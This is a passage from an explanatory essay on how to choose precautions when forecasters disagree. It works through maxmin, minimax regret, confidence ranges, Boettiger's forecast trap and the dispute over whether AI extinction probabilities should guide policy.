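A client who can't settle on weights for the forecasters can use decision rules that don't need them. Suppose the precaution still prevents a loss of 200 but now costs 10, so the threshold is 5%. The table shows each choice's expected loss and its regret, which is how much worse it is than the best choice under the same forecast.

| Forecast | Loss from waiting | Loss from acting | Regret from waiting | Regret from acting |
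|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| B (2%) | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C (10%) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean | 8.07 | 10 | | |
| Worst | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |

A client who minimises expected loss using the plain average of the forecasts should wait, because the expected loss is 8.07 from waiting and 10 from acting. A client who uses maxmin expected utility chooses the action whose worst expected result is best. This client acts, because waiting could mean an expected loss of 20, against 10 for acting. A client who uses minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, and also acts, but only by a narrow margin, because the largest regret is 9.8 from acting and 10 from waiting. When the precaution costs 1, all three rules lead to buying it.

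For a yes-or-no precaution like this one, each rule is equivalent to acting on a single probability. Averaging uses the mean forecast, 4.03%, so the client should pay up to 8.07. Minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the lowest and highest forecasts, 5.05%, which raises the limit to 10.1. Maxmin gives the same answer as using the highest forecast, 10%, which raises it to 20. B's forecast affects only the limit under averaging. If two more forecasters copied A's 0.1%, that limit would fall from 8.07 to 4.92, and the other two would not change.

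Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maxmin its mathematical basis in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would pay less for a $100 bet on either color than for a $100 bet on a fair coin. No single probability of red explains this, since the probabilities of red and black must add up to 100%. But someone might consider every probability of red from 30% to 70% and value each bet at its lowest expected payoff, which is $30. A half share in each bet pays $50 for certain, so this person prefers the mixture to either bet alone.

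Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this preference for hedging into an axiom: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy this axiom and several others chooses as if comparing worst cases over some set of probabilities. That set is derived from the person's own choices. Using the forecasts of A, B and C as the set is a further step, and nothing in the theorem justifies including or excluding a particular expert.

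*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio) proposes minimax regret for choosing climate policies when several models disagree and nobody can credibly weight them. This rule is usually less extreme than maxmin because it also counts the money a precaution wastes if the low forecast is right.

### A range that widens with the stakes

Maxmin applied to all the forecasts uses the same range of probabilities whether the stakes are minor or catastrophic. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg adapt Brian Hill's confidence approach, in which a more important decision calls for a wider range of probabilities.

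They worked with scientists at a large insurance company that buys hurricane forecasts from specialist firms. One leading firm averages 13 models, some of which rest on incompatible theories about why Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls. Usable records go back at most 120 years, yet the British regulator requires insurers to limit their risk of ruin to once in 200 years. Some insurers distrust the average so much that they multiply it by a safety factor, which managers choose without a clear principle.

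The confidence approach replaces that factor with a sequence of judgments. The client picks a central forecast and draws wider and wider ranges around it. A wider range excludes less, so it deserves at least as much confidence as the narrower ones inside it. The client sorts the ranges into confidence levels, such as low, medium and high, then rates the stakes of the decision and uses a standing policy to set the level those stakes require. The client takes the narrowest range at that level and applies a decision rule, such as maxmin, only to that range.

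In an example from Roussos and colleagues, ten models put the probability that a hurricane will strike Fort Lauderdale in a given year at between 0.61% and 0.92%. An insurer wants to sell one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes that year, and it costs the insurer $5,000 to hold the necessary capital.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
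| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |
| Confidence approach, medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Confidence approach, high confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |

The approach gives a modest margin here because the models nearly agree. The required level of confidence matters much more for A, B and C, whose forecasts differ by a factor of 100. If a client starts from A because of its record, maxmin gives the following results.

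| Confidence required | Range | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.1% to 2% | 4 |
| High | 0.1% to 10% | 20 |

At a cost of 1, the client should act if the decision requires medium or high confidence. At a cost of 10, it should act only if the decision requires high confidence. This gives A's record some weight without letting it alone decide how to handle a catastrophic risk. The starting point still matters, because a client who began with B would pay up to 4 even at low confidence.

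The main benefit is consistency. A government that has set its policy in advance can't demand high confidence for one hazard and low confidence for a similar one just because it dislikes the cost. But the approach helps less when the forecasters are least reliable. If nobody can identify a central forecast or rank the models, Roussos and colleagues recommend using the full range of forecasts. If the models may all have missed something, even that range deserves only low confidence, so a decision that requires high confidence needs a wider range, which in the extreme case runs from 0 to 100%. Under maxmin, a range that wide would justify any precaution that costs less than the disaster.

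### When a better forecast leads to a worse decision

Even a client who knew for certain which forecaster had the best scores might get better results by following a different one. Boettiger (2022) used simulated fisheries to show how this can happen in *The Forecast Trap*.

In his first simulation, a manager wants to protect cormorants while allowing people to catch striped bass and herring. The manager can count the cormorants and bass but not the herring, and must choose a fixed level of fishing. One model predicted the bass and cormorant populations accurately. The other overestimated the bass and underestimated the cormorants, and many outcomes fell outside its predicted range. Yet the policy based on the inaccurate model achieved nearly the best possible result by the manager's measure of success, while the policy based on the accurate model achieved only 38% of the best possible result.

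Boettiger explains why with a simpler, single-species fishery. The best long-run policy is to keep the stock near the size at which it grows fastest, so the manager mainly needs to know that size. One model was badly wrong about how fast the fish multiplied but right about the stock size at which growth peaked. The other followed the true growth curve closely and had much better forecasting scores, but it led to overfishing because it put the peak at too small a stock.

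The manager would have had little sign of a problem, because fishing kept the stock low, as the second model predicted, and each year's count seemed to confirm that model. A manager who began 99% confident in the first model and updated correctly on the yearly counts soon switched to the second, and then caught fewer fish and kept a smaller stock than a manager who ignored the new data. Adding more models, for a total of 42, reduced the harm but did not remove it.

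Boettiger chose these cases to show that the trap exists, and he says they can't show how common it is. A forecast of a single disaster is also simpler, because a client who knew its true probability would need no other forecast. But scores can mislead this client in a similar way, since they measure accuracy across all questions, while the decision depends on whether one forecast is above or below a threshold. If A is wrong, a client who follows it may also not find out for a long time, because every year without a disaster seems to support A's 0.1%.

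A fishery manager can escape this problem by trying something no model recommends, such as a smaller catch, and seeing whether the stock responds as predicted. But nobody can test a forecast of catastrophe by leaving out the precaution. Boettiger's other suggestions, which apply more widely, are to consider a broader set of models and to prefer a policy that performs acceptably under many of them to one that is ideal under the best-scoring model.

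### Alarming forecasts and false alarms

Cautious rules give whoever makes the highest forecast a large influence on the decision. If a fourth forecaster joined and said 40%, the most a maxmin client would pay for the precaution would rise from 20 to 80. The limit would rise from 10.1 to 40.1 under minimax regret, and from 8.07 to 26 under the plain average. All of these rules treat the new forecast the same way whether the newcomer is well informed or exaggerating.

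This influence becomes expensive when there are many hazards. Suppose a government faces 30 separate risks, each with a potential loss of 200 and a precaution that costs 19, and for each one some expert gives a probability of 10%. A maxmin government buys every precaution and spends 570. If the true probabilities are all 0.1%, the expected loss without precautions is only 6. But maxmin doesn't always favour precautions, because if a precaution might itself cause a disaster, the client has to count the worst forecast of that too.

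A defender of caution can reply that false alarms are normal when a loss is large. If the true risk is 2% and the client buys 50 precautions at a cost of 1 each, about 49 will be unnecessary, but together the 50 will prevent a loss of 200 on average. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting innocent people.

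His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The company at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected and the company's managers overruled their engineers. In an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Given this thousandfold disagreement, waiting for warmer weather would have been a small sacrifice. The same reasoning gives less support to a precaution that stops a useful technology for years, because a false alarm would do much more harm.

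The principle gives an absurd result when taken to its limit, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If someone claims that an action has a one in a trillion chance of causing a loss of 10¹⁵, the expected loss is 1,000, and if the client doubts the claim, that person can always name a larger loss. Ord and colleagues answer that many such claims cancel out. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and without a plausible mechanism neither seems more likely. This answer doesn't cover claims that do have a plausible mechanism. Price admits that practical answers must rely on the judgment of the experts who raise the concern, but says the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people cite are far from tiny. There is a separate dispute about whether those probabilities mean anything.

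### Whether AI extinction probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on the existing estimates. They accept that forecasters may study the subject and companies may use the results, but say that governments owe the public a justification when they restrict people's freedom.

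They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to deduce it from a reliable theory. This works reasonably well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory exists for the development and control of AI. The third is personal judgment, and they call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the upper-quartile forecast among AI experts was 12% and the lower-quartile forecast among superforecasters was close to zero.

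They argue that a good track record doesn't make the judgments reliable, because you can't tell from it whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that reliably showing the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

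Those figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and luck on the others hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 1,000 questions with true probabilities below 1% would be enough to detect the difference under the log score. So researchers could in principle detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but only for kinds of event with a thousand cases to study, which excludes extinction.

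Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because they think those who want to restrict AI have to prove their case. Price puts the burden of proof on the other side, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would do so much harm. All three assign the burden of proof according to the harm a mistake would do. Better probabilities would not fully settle their disagreement, which arises because Price considers the lives lost if a warning is ignored, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider the freedom lost if a restriction is unjustified.

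In a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) points out that calling the risk "negligible" or not urgent is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, thinks policymakers gain more from identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe than from the exact spread of the estimates. A reader commenting on the Narayanan and Kapoor essay argues that uncertainty also weakens the essay's own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. If nobody can estimate that risk, the reader objects, it is unclear how anyone could know that restrictions would increase it.

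Another comment on the essay raises the problem that a forecast of any preventable disaster depends on which precautions the forecaster expects people to take. If astronomers were certain that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be almost zero, but that would be a terrible reason to cancel the deflection programme. A client needs to know how much a precaution would change the probability, and many forecasts of AI catastrophe don't state which precautions they assume. If C's 10% already allows for a strong government response, the risk without one is higher. If A's 0.1% assumes that governments will act, A may not be advising against the precaution.

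The two sides' policy advice overlaps. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are valuable in several scenarios, and warns that waiting for experts to agree is not a realistic plan. But requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible would rule out fire insurance, since nobody would insure a house that can't burn. The requirement gives the lowest forecast as much influence over the decision as maxmin gives the highest, and a client who thinks 2% is plausible has no reason to accept either extreme.

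### Precautions that depend less on the number

A client often has an option between full precaution and none. Suppose the full precaution costs 10 and takes years to prepare, but spending 0.5 now would let the client carry it out quickly later. Suppose also that a recognisable warning comes before 80% of disasters, and that a false alarm occurs in 5% of cases where there is no disaster. The client spends the 0.5, watches for the warning, and pays the 10 only if it comes.

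| | Wait | Act now | Prepare and watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if A is right | 0.2 | 10 | 1.05 |
| Expected loss if B is right | 4 | 10 | 1.95 |
| Expected loss if C is right | 20 | 10 | 5.75 |
| Mean loss | 8.07 | 10 | 2.92 |
| Largest regret | 14.25 | 9.8 | 0.85 |

The three rules gave different answers when the only choices were to wait or to act, but all of them lead to preparing and watching when that is added as a third choice. Preparing and watching is the best of the three under B's and C's forecasts, and under A's it wastes less than 1.

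The plan depends on good warnings. If only 30% of disasters gave a warning, the expected loss under C's forecast would be 15.25, and a maxmin client would again choose to act at once. The warning also has to come early enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that if the shortest forecasts for human-level AI are right, many preparations may not be ready in time, and recommends starting immediately with those that work quickly.

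The people involved need to agree on the response before the warning comes. In this example, the warning is 16 times as likely before a disaster as otherwise. It would raise B's forecast to about 25% and C's to 64%, but A's only to 1.6%, which is below the 5% threshold for spending 10. Someone who trusts A would argue for ignoring the warning. The *Challenger* engineers faced a similar argument a few hours before launch, when their managers were under pressure to change their recommendation against launching. A temperature limit that everyone had accepted months earlier would have been harder to overrule.

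Agreeing on warning signs also exposes contradictions. Hickman gives an example in which a skeptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the skeptic's estimate would rise to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total. A client who asks for all three numbers can point out the contradiction while there is still time to reconsider.

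The client can also pay for more information, and can calculate the most it is worth. Suppose the precaution costs 10, the client gives each forecaster equal weight, and a study could reveal which one is right. Without the study, the client waits and has an expected loss of 8.07. With it, the client would wait if A or B is right and take the precaution if C is, for an average loss of 4.73. The study is therefore worth up to 3.33. If the precaution cost only 1, the study would be worth at most 0.27, because the client would take the precaution without the study and would change that decision only if the study showed that A was right.

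Real studies rarely reveal so much. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the best question participants found would have reduced the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about one percentage point. Checking the forecasters' reasoning may be more productive. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team try to show that the danger is real while another makes an impartial assessment. They also suggest testing a model of catastrophes on smaller disasters of the same kind. If A's method implies two minor accidents a decade and there have been ten, the client has some evidence against the method.

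Some spending reduces the harm from a disaster that nobody prevents. At the panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School, the disaster-management specialist Juliette Kayyem described success as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. Emergency supplies and spare hospital beds are useful in a pandemic, an earthquake or an industrial accident, so the client can add up their probabilities. If a measure would prevent a loss of 200 in any of six unrelated disasters, each with a probability of 0.1%, the expected saving is about 1.2. At a cost of 1, the measure is worth buying even if the client believes A about all six.
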